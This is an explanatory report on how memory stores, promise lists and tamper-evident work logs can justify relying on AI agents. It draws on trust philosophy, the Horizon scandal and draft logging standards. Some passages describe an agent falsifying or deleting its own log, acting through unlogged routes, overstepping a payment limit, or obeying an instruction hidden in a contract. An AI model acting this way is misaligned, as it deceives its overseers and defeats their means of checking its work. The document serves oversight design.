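# Records as grounds for relying on AI agents: memory, promises and work logs

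## Relying on an AI agent, and the three records that bear on it

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it calls tools, reads their results and calls more tools until it stops or hands control back to a person. Companies run agents to write software, answer customers and do office work, and a single job can last for hours with nobody watching. Anyone who acts on the assumption that an agent did something, or will do it, is a relying party, and needs a reason to think the assumption true. Records can supply part of that reason: records of what the agent remembered, what it promised and what it did. (To "remember", for an agent, means that software stored some data; to "promise" means that the agent's words stated an obligation towards somebody. Neither word implies an inner life.)

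### Model, harness and tool calls

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or pay an invoice. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it text, carries out its requests and returns the results. A tool call is one of these requests, for example to read a file or send a message, written in a structured form that software can execute.

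In an invented example, a firm (the operator) gives an office agent 40 supplier contracts to review. The harness sends the model its instructions, the list of available tools and the task. The model responds with a tool call to open the first contract. The harness opens the file, adds its text to everything the model has received so far, and sends it all back. The model then makes another tool call to open the next file, write a note or ask someone a question, and the cycle repeats until it produces an ordinary message with no tool call. During the review, Alice, who is responsible for the firm's payments, writes that any payment above 5,000 euros needs her approval. The agent stores this rule and promises her a payment schedule once the review is complete.

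The transcript is the complete record of such a run, including the model's messages and reasoning, the tool calls and their results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, uses the term this way. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

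Anthropic also tests model and harness together, and its *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a case that shows why. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish jobs early as it neared the limit on how much text it could take in, so the engineers had the harness clear the text and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, and the fix became unnecessary. A history of good work is therefore evidence about a particular pairing of model and harness, and it may stop being informative when the operator changes either one.

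Training sets a model's internal numbers, and running the model does not normally change them. The model then works from whatever text the harness supplies, up to a limit called the context window. Each new session starts with a fresh window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* says that a new session "begins with no memory of what came before". So Alice's rule outlasts Monday's session only if the agent writes it to a file or database on Monday and the harness puts it back into the model's input on Tuesday. If either step fails, the model will draft a 7,000-euro payment on Tuesday like any other.

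Something similar can happen within one long session. When the text outgrows the context window, the harness may replace older messages with a summary or drop old tool results, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to know which of these later steps will need. Its engineers responded by recording every event in a log outside the window. Software only adds to this log, and the harness can fetch earlier passages from it.

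### Trust and reliance

What would justify Alice in counting on that schedule? Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) describes trust as reliance on another's good will. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never been acting for their sake. Betrayal is possible only where there was trust. Reliance can also continue after trust is lost. People may keep buying from a shop after someone has poisoned food on its shelves, because they now count on the poisoner's fear of the new security guards.

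Baier also analysed trust as entrusting, where one party hands another something valuable and leaves them some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple oversteps that discretion, however kind the intention. This part of Baier's account applies easily to AI agents, although the part about good will does not. An agent that began paying suppliers when Alice had asked for a schedule would overstep as the babysitter did.

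Katherine Hawley's *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014) drops good will from the definition of trust. On Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Relying on them only means acting on the supposition that they will do it. Hawley's example, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, is a colleague who always brings too much lunch to work. You may come to rely on the leftovers, but the colleague never committed to feeding you. Commitments in Hawley's sense can be unspoken, and they can come with a role.

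Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, found a gap in Hawley's definition of distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. A shopper who fully believes an online retailer's promise to deliver by Christmas may still buy from the local store out of loyalty to local business. The shopper does not rely on the retailer, but does not distrust it either. Tallant therefore counts non-reliance as distrust only when doubts about performance cause it. Similarly, if Alice rereads every contract because the firm's auditors require it, her rereading does not show that she distrusts the agent.

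Hawley's account seems to bring agents closer to trust, since "I will send you the schedule" has the form of a commitment. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argued that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Ryan accepted that people can have confidence in a system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system feels nothing about being counted on, so it cannot act from good will, and nobody can hold it responsible, so it cannot owe anything in the way a person does. People can only predict what it will do from its past performance, which Ryan calls reliance. The distinction matters in practice because calling the software trustworthy may excuse its developers and users from responsibility. Ryan was writing about the narrow systems of 2020, but greater competence alone would not give a system good will or allow anyone to hold it responsible.

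Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, defend a less demanding notion of trustworthiness, as a disposition to meet one's obligations. They hold that having a function is enough to create such obligations, as a heart ought to pump blood. *Beyond the algorithm* explains that, on their view, an AI system gets its functions from its designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance. In response to the point about betrayal, Kelp and Simion suggest that reliance differs from trust as predicting that something will happen differs from having a right to expect it, and that functions give us that right. They add that people already say they trust a well-maintained car and distrust the neighbour's wreck, so anyone who restricts trust to persons has to explain away this way of speaking.

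Their critics replied with the example of YouTube's recommender system. If its function is to keep people watching, it could do so by spreading conspiracy theories and still count as perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it would be trustworthy for that task, but deny that this makes it trustworthy for any other. That seems right, but it means that calling an agent "trustworthy" is meaningless unless the task is named. An agent might be trustworthy for getting through 40 contracts but not for respecting a payment limit.

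A more general objection is that accounts that leave out motives cannot explain why trustworthiness seems to be more than reliability. Hawley acknowledged this objection, and Kelsall (2022) argues that it rests on a mistake. Alice doesn't need to settle the dispute, because nobody in it denies that she may rely on the agent if the evidence of its performance is good.

### Trusting a system to keep a stated contract

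*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues, 2021) defines trust relative to a "contract", meaning any behaviour that someone wants to count on. Jacovi and colleagues insist that people make the contract explicit. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining that contract. A person trusts the system to the contract if they perceive the system as trustworthy in that respect and accept vulnerability to its actions. The office agent has at least three contracts, and could keep any one of them while breaking the others: read all 40 supplier contracts, make no payment above 5,000 euros without Alice's approval, and deliver the schedule after the review.

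An agent does not need motives or feelings to be trustworthy in this sense. Trustworthiness to a contract is a capability, and conduct is evidence of that capability whatever causes the conduct. If the agent asks for approval every time a payment exceeds the limit, it is keeping the contract, and Alice does not need to decide whether it cares. The user's psychology does matter to Jacovi and colleagues, who reserve "trust" for automation to which the user attributes intent and accept "reliance" for the rest. So if Alice attributes no intent to the agent, she relies on it, in their vocabulary and in Ryan's.

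They also distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that a change in what the system can do would change the trust. To test this, they propose measuring users' trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. Trust that comes from an attractive interface will not change. Suppose the firm swaps in a weaker model that skips a third of the contracts and writes summaries that sound just as confident. If Alice sees only the summaries, her confidence will stay the same, so it was unwarranted even when the agent was doing excellent work. The best argument for keeping records is that a record of which files the harness opened would let her notice the skipped contracts and lower her confidence.

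The record can be useful even if it doesn't show high performance. Jacovi and colleagues compare two models that are each right half the time. One guesses at random, while the other errs in a known pattern, so a user can tell when to believe it. If Alice learned that the agent misreads contracts in Polish and almost no others, she could send the Polish ones to a colleague and rely on the agent for the rest.

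This sort of evidence is like a doctor's long history of correct diagnoses, rather than the doctor's reasons for today's diagnosis. Jacovi and colleagues call the resulting trust extrinsic, and point out that it is trust in the method of evaluation. The data therefore have to be accurate, future cases have to resemble past ones, and the evaluation has to measure what the contract requires. *Trust in AI* (2022) expresses the idea as a score, which is a person's subjective likelihood, given the available evidence about a model's behaviour, that the model will succeed on the contract. People should then weigh the score against the risks and consequences before deciding how much human involvement to keep. A likelihood of 95 per cent might be high enough for sorting contracts by date but far too low for sending money.

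### The objection that audit damages trust

Keeping more records can make matters worse. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, from that year's BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) argued that two decades of audit had done this in British public life. Doctors spent time on required paperwork that they could have spent diagnosing patients. Regulators chose performance indicators that were easy to measure, and institutions then worked to improve their scores. Hospitals, for example, had reason to favour whichever procedures shortened the waiting list fastest. People wrote less truthfully when they knew that everything they wrote would become public. Meanwhile, reported mistrust grew. O'Neill also thought it was confused to try to replace trust with guarantees, since every system of guarantees ultimately depends on somebody whom others have to trust.

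The best reply comes largely from O'Neill herself, who objected to one style of accountability but favoured checking. She argued that well-placed trust comes from active inquiry, in which people can trace a specific claim or undertaking to a particular source and test that source. Her term "intelligent accountability" means giving an account to others who have the time and experience to assess it. A record that lets Alice trace a promise to the message containing it, and then to the file that fulfilled it, is much closer to this than to a league table.

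Some of the damage O'Neill described also has no counterpart in software. The harness can log tool calls as it executes them, which takes no attention away from the contracts, and an agent has no professional pride to hurt. Two of her points still apply. A firm that ranks agents by the share of promises kept will end up favouring agents that promise little, and there is too much to read. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed recorded sessions of coding agents with real developers. The 5,475 sessions that had a log contained 355,942 tool calls, about 65 each, and few managers will go through 65 entries to check one afternoon's work. The regress is real, but it ends with the people who write and run the logging software, and because they are people, Alice can trust or distrust them in Baier's full sense.

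### Memory store, list of promises, work log

Three records bear on whether Alice may rely on the agent. They differ in who writes them, which affects how strong each is as evidence.

| Record | What it holds in the example | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store | The rule that payments above 5,000 euros need Alice's approval | Usually the agent, through a tool call; the harness feeds it back in later sessions |
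| List of promises | A payment schedule, owed to Alice once the review is complete | The agent, or separate software that reads its messages |
| Work log | Each contract file opened, each message sent, with the results | The harness or other software, never the model |

The work log has the strongest claim to independence because the model decides which tool calls to make but does not write the entries. The agent's closing message to the user, its self-report, is not independent, because the agent writes it about itself. It is also incomplete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that self-reports referred to about one action in eleven. A log can show that the harness opened contract 17 and passed the text to the model, but a person has to read the contract to find out whether the agent's summary of it is correct.

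The agent usually chooses what to keep in the memory store and how to word it. It might naturally write "Alice approves large payments" and leave out the figure of 5,000 euros. Because the agent writes to the store through a tool call, the harness can log the text and time of each entry, and a reader can compare the text with what Alice wrote.

The list of promises is the record an operator is most likely to lack. The closest thing in common use is the task list that some harnesses let an agent keep. Agents used a task list in 1,211 of the 5,851 sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, about a fifth. A task list records what the agent intends to do, but not necessarily to whom it owes the work. A firm that wants to know what its agent owes Alice has to build the list of promises. It can instruct the agent to record each promise, which the agent may forget to do, or have other software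 extract promises from the agent's messages, which the software may misread.

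## Deciding what a record has to prove

Suppose a supplier bills the firm for another year because nobody cancelled contract 17 in time. The firm produces its work log, which has an entry for opening the contract on 12 January. That entry does not prove that the agent understood the notice period, and the supplier may suspect that someone added it last week.

The first step is to write down the claim, as a sentence that a particular person might dispute, before designing the record. Much of the evidence exists only while the agent is working. For example, if nobody kept a copy of the text the harness passed to the model, nobody can find out later whether the agent misread a contract or the supplier replaced the file.

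In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) designed a logging system for agents around disputes of this kind. In one of their scenarios, a coding agent deletes a company's live database. Investigators would want to know which command ran, which automatic check let it through and whether a person approved it, so every log entry has a field for each. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the system is meant to reveal tampering with the entries it holds, but does not guarantee that every action reached the log.

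### Seven claims

When nobody has altered a log, people easily assume that it is accurate, and then that the agent did a good job. The table separates seven claims that a firm might want a record to support.

| Claim | In the contract review | Evidence that would support it | Why the claims above do not establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entries are unaltered (integrity) | Nobody has edited, removed or reordered Monday's entries | Fingerprints of the entries, kept by someone who cannot change the log | (Nothing above) |
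| None is missing (completeness) | There is an entry for every file opened and every message sent | A match with separate records, such as the file server's own | A well-protected log may never have received some of the actions |
| This agent and no other acted | The office agent sent the schedule, and not a colleague using the same login | A login that only this agent can use, and a record of the model and software running | A complete log may show only the shared login |
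| The entries are true of the world | The schedule that the log shows as sent reached Alice | Alice's inbox | The right agent may have received a false reply from a tool |
| The agent acted for the stated reason | It skipped contract 23 because it was a duplicate of contract 22 | Tests that change the supposed reason to see whether the conduct changes; with caution, the agent's written reasoning | Different reasons can lead to the same tool calls |
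| The result was good | The schedule has the right amounts and dates | A competent person's comparison of the schedule with the contracts | An agent can do what the log shows, for the reason it gave, and still misread a clause |
| It will act this way again | Next quarter's review will be as accurate | Results from many similar jobs with the same model and harness | One good result may be luck, and the next contracts may be harder |

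A record may have to prove which person acted, as well as which agent. Alice's rule requires her approval for a 7,000-euro payment, but an entry that reads "approved by Alice" proves little if the agent could have typed it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to that one action.

A log entry can be wrong even when software wrote it instead of the model. When the agent sends the schedule, the mail tool returns "sent" and the harness logs that response. If a spam filter then discards the message, the log still shows it as sent, although it was never delivered. Bindschaedler and colleagues log the tool's response and any resulting change, and leave out the agent's interpretation. This keeps the agent's mistakes out of the entry, but it can still contain the tool's.

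It is easier to refute an agent's stated reason with a log than to confirm it. If the agent says it skipped contract 23 because the text was the same as contract 22's, and the harness never opened contract 23, the explanation is false. If the harness opened both, the explanation may be true, but the agent may also have skipped the contract because it was running out of context window. Bindschaedler and colleagues log only the action the model proposed, not its reasoning. Reasoning text varies between providers and versions, it can expose private information, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. An operator who copies this design loses most of the evidence about the agent's reasons, which is acceptable if nobody is likely to dispute them.

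Alice does not have to prove the claims one by one in the order of the table. She can compare the schedule with the contracts without any log, and if the amounts and dates are right, the result was good even if someone has since deleted half the log's entries.

### Four situations

How much proof a claim needs depends on who could have interfered with the record. If the firm is honest and the agent just makes mistakes, Alice has little reason to suspect tampering. Entries may still be missing because of a crash or a wrong setting, and a tool may return a false result. But her main doubts will be about the agent's reasons, the quality of the schedule and the next review. An ordinary log and an afternoon spent rereading contracts would help her more than cryptography.

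A log is weaker evidence if the agent can write to it, even if the firm is just as honest. If the harness keeps the log in the folder where the agent saves its notes, an agent told to tidy the folder might delete the log, or "correct" it by adding an entry for a contract that the harness never opened. Because the agent can change the log, it is only another self-report, and the first four claims in the table are in doubt. Having separate software write the log where the agent has no permission to change it solves this problem.

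An operator may also have a motive to edit the log. If a supplier maintains that a firm's agent accepted a higher price on Tuesday, the firm holds the log that could settle the dispute. Many protected logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits can be detected. But as Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an article about an open-source logging tool, points out, an operator who holds the whole chain can delete Tuesday's entries and recompute the fingerprints, leaving no visible fault. A witness outside the operator's control that stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint would expose the deletion, but not whether the operator had switched the recorder off on Tuesday morning or fed it false entries from the start. A witness therefore mainly helps establish the log's integrity, and the supplier still has reason to doubt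 its completeness, the identity of the agent and the truth of the entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues assume an attacker who takes over the agent's computer at a certain moment. Others can still detect changes to entries made before then if fingerprints of those entries had already left the machine, but nobody can vouch for what the log records afterwards, including which agent acted. Entries may also be lost. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators faced roughly 17,600 actions over five days and could retrieve only some of the logs, according to Brian Kuan, the developer Help Net Security interviewed.

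Without taking over the computer, a supplier could manipulate an agent by hiding an instruction in a contract telling it to ignore the payment limit. If the agent obeyed, the log could still be unaltered, complete and true, and the right agent would have acted. But to find out why it acted, an investigator would need the text it had read.

### The Horizon convictions

British courts confused several of these claims in the Post Office cases. From 1999 the Post Office used Fujitsu's accounting software, Horizon, in branches run by subpostmasters. Horizon wrongly showed money missing from branches, and the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters for the shortfalls. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, a Press Association report from October 2026, puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Some went to prison and some took their own lives. In 2019 a group of subpostmasters proved in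 court that Horizon was unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the remaining convictions.

The main failure was that Horizon's figures were false, and a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged. The managers also lacked the information they needed to challenge those figures, and even a complete set of accounts would not have contained it. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs that a branch manager could not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the managers it prosecuted.

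The integrity of the records and the identity of the person acting were also in doubt. The High Court found in 2019 that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely without the manager's knowledge, so an entry in a branch's accounts did not prove that anyone in the branch had made it. The accounts also could not establish the reason for a real shortfall, because the figure would be the same whether it came from a clerk's mistake, theft by staff or a dishonest manager. The Post Office maintained that Horizon was "robust", but that described its general performance, and software that is almost always right can still be wrong about the branch before the court.

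### The presumption that computers work correctly

The law made these gaps easy to miss. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document in England and Wales to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made it inaccurate. They also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault was irrelevant to the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since 2000 courts have instead presumed that the computer was operating correctly at the time. If the other side shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on the evidence must prove that the software was working.

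So a branch manager had to show the first sign of a fault, while the Post Office held the information about the bugs. According to Solicitors Journal, the barrister Paul Marshall traces the presumption to the mistaken beliefs that most computer errors are apparent to the user and that most come from what the user enters. The Post Office had argued for the change in the law.

People disagree about how much harm the presumption did. Solicitors Journal calls the change in the law fatal for the subpostmasters. But Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, a Ministry of Justice press release from January 2025, the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and said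 no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court.

These accounts are compatible. A presumption can affect a case even if nobody quotes it, because the prosecutor never has to prove the point. The ministry is right that a prosecutor willing to hide bugs might also have vouched falsely for the system. But under the old test the Post Office would at least have had to offer evidence that Horizon worked, and the defence could have challenged that evidence.

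Reform has been slow. The ministry closed its call for evidence in April 2025 and promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". In March 2026, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the House of Lords debated an amendment that would have abolished the presumption. The amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited the minister's own comparison with France, which requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany, which requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Baroness Chakrabarti, who had proposed the amendment, withdrew it and trusted the minister to pursue the matter through court rules and guidance to prosecutors.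 Arbuthnot objected that this would leave the presumption in place.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those court rules, approved a draft on 1 May 2026 for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked. The concern is reasonable, since prosecutors use computer evidence in large numbers of routine driving cases. The draft concerns Part 20, on hearsay, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, amend nothing between Part 18 and Part 24. At the end of June, then, the presumption was still in force and the new rules were still a draft. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reported in May that the Post Office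 was contesting three appeals against convictions based on software older than Horizon.

The reform that the ministry outlined in 2025 would be hard to apply to an agent's records. The ministry wanted to cover evidence that software generates, including AI output, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures, such as emails and photographs. The agent's summary of 40 contracts is clearly generated. The work log is closer to a captured record, although the tool results in it may include another program's calculations.

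A firm that expects disputes should not rely on the presumption to fill the gap between what its log shows and what it has to prove. It can keep the test results and fault reports for its recording software with the log, and decide in advance how the other side will get to see them. In the March debate, Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a computer error could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

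## Recording what the agent did

When the office agent emails the payment schedule to Alice, it may mention the email in its notes, the harness executes the tool call, a gateway may relay the request, and the mail server delivers the message. The firm could keep a record at any of these points, and each record would lack something another contains.

### Four places to record an action

The agent's own notes may give the reason for an action, such as why it treated contract 23 as a duplicate, but the agent can leave things out or make mistakes. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which an agent may record its own actions only where nobody else has vouched for its identity. The first entry in such a log should state that the agent is recording itself.

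The harness has the text it sent to the model, every tool call the model requested and every result. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, recommend that harness code write the log entries, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They also recommend storing the log where the agent cannot modify it. This takes care, because a coding agent can often run any command on the computer that runs the harness. If both use the same account, the agent can change the harness's files.

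A harness log can also be too coarse. If the agent writes and runs a script that emails 40 suppliers, the harness may log only a single command.

A gateway is a separate server that relays requests from the agent to its tools. It can write an entry before it forwards a request, and it would log each of the script's 40 emails separately if they passed through it. But it does not have the conversation, so its log cannot show which of Alice's messages led to an email. Sharif reasons that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit anything. That may be true of the software, but the company running it could have such an incentive.

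The last place where an agent's actions can be recorded is the system it acts on, such as the mail server or the bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, want every tool and service to record requests as they arrive, instead of relying on the agent's reports of them. The mail server's record is the best evidence that a message left the firm. But it doesn't include emails that the harness blocked, and if the agent shares a login with a colleague, it can't show which of them sent a message.

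| Where the record is | What it misses | Can the agent write to it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's notes | Whatever the agent omits or gets wrong | Yes |
| The harness | Actions inside a script or tool; anything the model's provider adds on its own servers | Not if the log is under an account the agent cannot use |
| A gateway | The conversation; actions that stay on the agent's own computer | Not if it runs on another computer with its own passwords |
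| The systems acted upon | The reason for a request; attempts that never arrived; actions elsewhere | Usually not, unless the agent has administrator rights there |

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions come from several sources, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent was given. In the contract review, the firm writes the task, the harness adds tool descriptions and Alice's stored rule, and the provider may add instructions that are easy to forget because the firm never receives them. The separate pieces may change later, so the harness should save the full text it sent for each model call.

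A harness log and the existing file and mail server records are probably enough for an agent that reviews contracts. A gateway is worth the extra work once the agent can move money.

### Every action has to pass the recorder

If an action bypasses the recorder, it doesn't appear in the log. For example, the agent might send three emails through the mail tool and a fourth from a script that connects directly to the mail server. Even if the log of the first three were accurate and unaltered, Alice would not know about the fourth.

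The remedy is to control access. An agent that has the mail password can send mail from any script it writes. If only the gateway has the password, and the mail server refuses connections from anywhere else, such a script fails. The operator has to do this for every system that matters and can easily overlook one. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that their design leaves this problem open, since an attacker who controls a web page could steer the agent towards a route that nobody logs.

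Recorders also break down, so the operator has to decide whether the agent may keep working when the log is unavailable. Stopping is safer when the agent makes payments, but a gap in the log may be tolerable when it reads contracts. If a crash interrupts the log, Sharif's draft requires an entry documenting the gap once the agent resumes.

For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft also requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another afterwards with the outcome. The first entry is meant to prove that the authorisation came before the action. It also helps if the computer fails halfway through a payment, because the firm will find a first entry without a second and know that it has to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

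Writing the entry before the action also makes the record of a refusal more convincing. A log showing that the harness rejected a payment before anything ran is evidence that the limit worked. An entry written an hour later might only describe a payment that failed for some other reason. Sharif's format labels each entry as written before, during or after the action, although the label is only as reliable as the software that writes it.

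The firm can look for gaps in its log by comparing it with the records of the systems that received the agent's requests. Suppose the harness log for Monday evening shows 46 file reads and three emails. The file server also shows 46 reads by the agent's account, but the mail server shows four messages. Either the agent sent the fourth by a route the harness didn't log, or somebody else used its account. If the mail server had shown only two messages, one of the logged emails would never have reached it.

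Matching individual actions is better than comparing totals, because two errors can cancel out and leave the totals equal. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose an identifier that travels with each request, so an auditor can later join the records of the user, the agent and the service. They trust the agent's log only partly and rely on the service's records to corroborate it.

Some mismatches are harmless, as when a tool retries a slow request and leaves one entry in the harness log but two at the bank. Matching also works poorly unless the agent has its own account on each system, and it cannot reveal a missing entry for a file that the agent read on its own computer. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their design does not help if a service refuses to record what happened, or if the operators of all the parts collude.

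### Eight fields for one action

Once the operator has chosen where to record, it has to decide what goes into an entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose eight fields for each action. Suppose the contract review turns up an unpaid invoice for 7,000 euros, and Alice asks the office agent to pay it. The office agent passes the job to a subagent, which is another agent that it starts for one task. The entry for the payment might look like this:

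| Field | Entry no. 6 in the payment subagent's log, 14 January, 14:08 |
|---|---|
| Intent (the action the model proposed) | Pay invoice 2291 under contract 12: 7,000 euros, today |
| Policy check | Rule "payments above 5,000 euros", version 3. Result: ask Alice |
| Human approval | Alice, 14:07. Question on her screen: "Pay 7,000 euros for invoice 2291 to the account ending 4410?" Her signature covers this payment only |
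| Execution (the request that ran) | Transfer request to the bank: 7,000.00 euros, account ending 4410, reference 2291 |
| Effects | Bank's reply: accepted, payment number 88213, money leaves on 15 January |
| Context sources | Fingerprints of contract 12, invoice 2291 and the stored approval rule; live system, not a test copy |
| Code version | Fingerprints of the agent software and the payment tool |
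| Delegation | Request from the office agent, entry 212 in its log. Authority: pay invoice 2291, up to 7,000 euros |

The record of the policy check needs a version number because rules change. If Alice raises the limit to 10,000 euros in March, someone investigating in June has to know which limit applied in January. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose giving each permission change its own entry, with the old state, the new state and the person responsible.

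The approval field contains the question as well as the answer. If the question had left out the account number, Alice's "yes" would not show that she had agreed to pay that account. Shah and Kathrotia would also record how many times an approval has been used, which would reveal a second payment made under the same approval.

Operators' existing logs may lack these details. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that ran old agent logs through rule-checking software. The logs rarely included approvals and never times, so the software could do little more than flag risky types of action.

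The fingerprints in the context field identify which version of a document the agent used, but nobody can recover the document from them. If the supplier later replaces contract 12, the firm can tell that the file has changed, but it can read the old version only if it kept a copy. Similarly, naming a version in the code field does not prove that it was the one running.

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and then looked for the policy check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the policy field returned only the relevant one. They acknowledge that they wrote both the failures and the searches, and that a plain log is a weak baseline compared with a mature audit system. Still, filling in a field at the time takes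 little effort, and the information may be impossible to reconstruct later.

### Why proposal, execution and effect are separate

If the entry had a single field that read "paid 7,000 euros", it could hide differences between the model's request, the request that reached the bank and what the bank did. For example, the model might write the amount as "7.000", as a German invoice would, and the payment tool might read that as seven euros. Separate fields would let the firm compare the proposal with the execution and see that the tool needs repair. The firm could wrongly conclude that the supplier had received 7,000 euros if it logged only the proposal, or that the agent had asked to pay seven if it logged only the execution.

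When Alice refuses a payment, the entry has a proposal but no execution. An operator who logs only the actions that ran has no record of these refused payments, and so loses the evidence of how often the agent tries to exceed its limit.

A command can also run exactly as the model wrote it and have effects nobody expected. An agent clearing out "old drafts" might delete a folder that held the only signed copies of 12 contracts. The execution field would contain an ordinary delete command, and only the effects field would show that the contracts were gone.

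An action's effects can also take time. The bank accepts the transfer on 14 January but could reject it the next day, so the firm needs a later entry that refers back to this one.

Some failures happen between actions, where none of the eight fields applies. For example, when the harness summarises the older messages of a long session, the summary may leave out Alice's rule. On a test that Shah and Kathrotia cite, such summaries kept on average only 17 per cent of the limits users had set. Shah and Kathrotia therefore propose that the harness write an entry whenever it moves or rewrites text, including which of the user's limits survived and where to find the original. In 240 runs with planted faults, they found that these records revealed causes and violations that logs of tool calls alone did not.

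### Calls by subagents

The subagent's log shows who asked for the payment only through its delegation field, which points to entry 212 in the office agent's log. That entry records the handover, and from there a reader can trace the job back to Alice's message. The field also records how much authority the subagent received. The subagent was not authorized to pay a second invoice, even one under 5,000 euros.

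The office agent's log and its subagents' logs should link to each other. If only the subagents' logs contain links, nobody will notice when a subagent has no log. Sharif's draft gives each agent working in parallel its own session number and requires the parent's log to state that number, so a reader can tell when a log is missing.

Kühlewind and Birkholz give an example of why this matters between companies. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake, or whom to ask for a refund. Their design records each handover in an entry that lists the two parties, the permission and its limits. One sample entry lets a subagent send email for just under half an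 hour.

The same links create a privacy problem, because an identifier that follows a request through several companies also lets them piece together the user's activity. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only certain auditors can read it, or using a different identifier for each service.

### Common formats are still proposals

A shared format would let an auditor read logs from different vendors with the same tools. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, comes closest to one. Its conventions give standard names to details such as the model, the tool and the amount of text processed. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* marks the entries for agents as "Development", and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* does the same for calls to a model. Wang's *OpenTelemetry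 GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August.

The field names can still change. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the revisions, one of which renamed the field for the model's provider. A search for the old name would miss every later entry, so a firm should store the version of the conventions with its log. It will probably also have to add its own fields for approvals and policy checks. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that operators use these tools mainly for debugging, and that their design assumes the operator has no reason to alter the log.

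The other candidates are drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it lapses after six months unless someone renews it. The IETF's website lists Sharif's format and Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture as individual drafts, which means the IETF has not adopted either.

In May 2026, Kühlewind requested a meeting to set up a working group on the subject (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). The IETF declined the request on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new revision of their own draft in September. They name another draft, *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), as the main candidate for recording conversations. It defines a format for these records, in a version that was due to expire at the end of August.

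The drafts also disagree about what to keep. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores fingerprints of them instead. That protects personal data, but Alice could find out how much the agent had paid, and to whom, only if the firm kept the originals elsewhere. Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, keeps inputs and outputs in each entry but leaves them out when calculating the entry's fingerprint. Somebody could therefore change the account number in the payment entry and the log would still pass its integrity check. Stone also acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and produce a valid log of them.

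### What EU law requires

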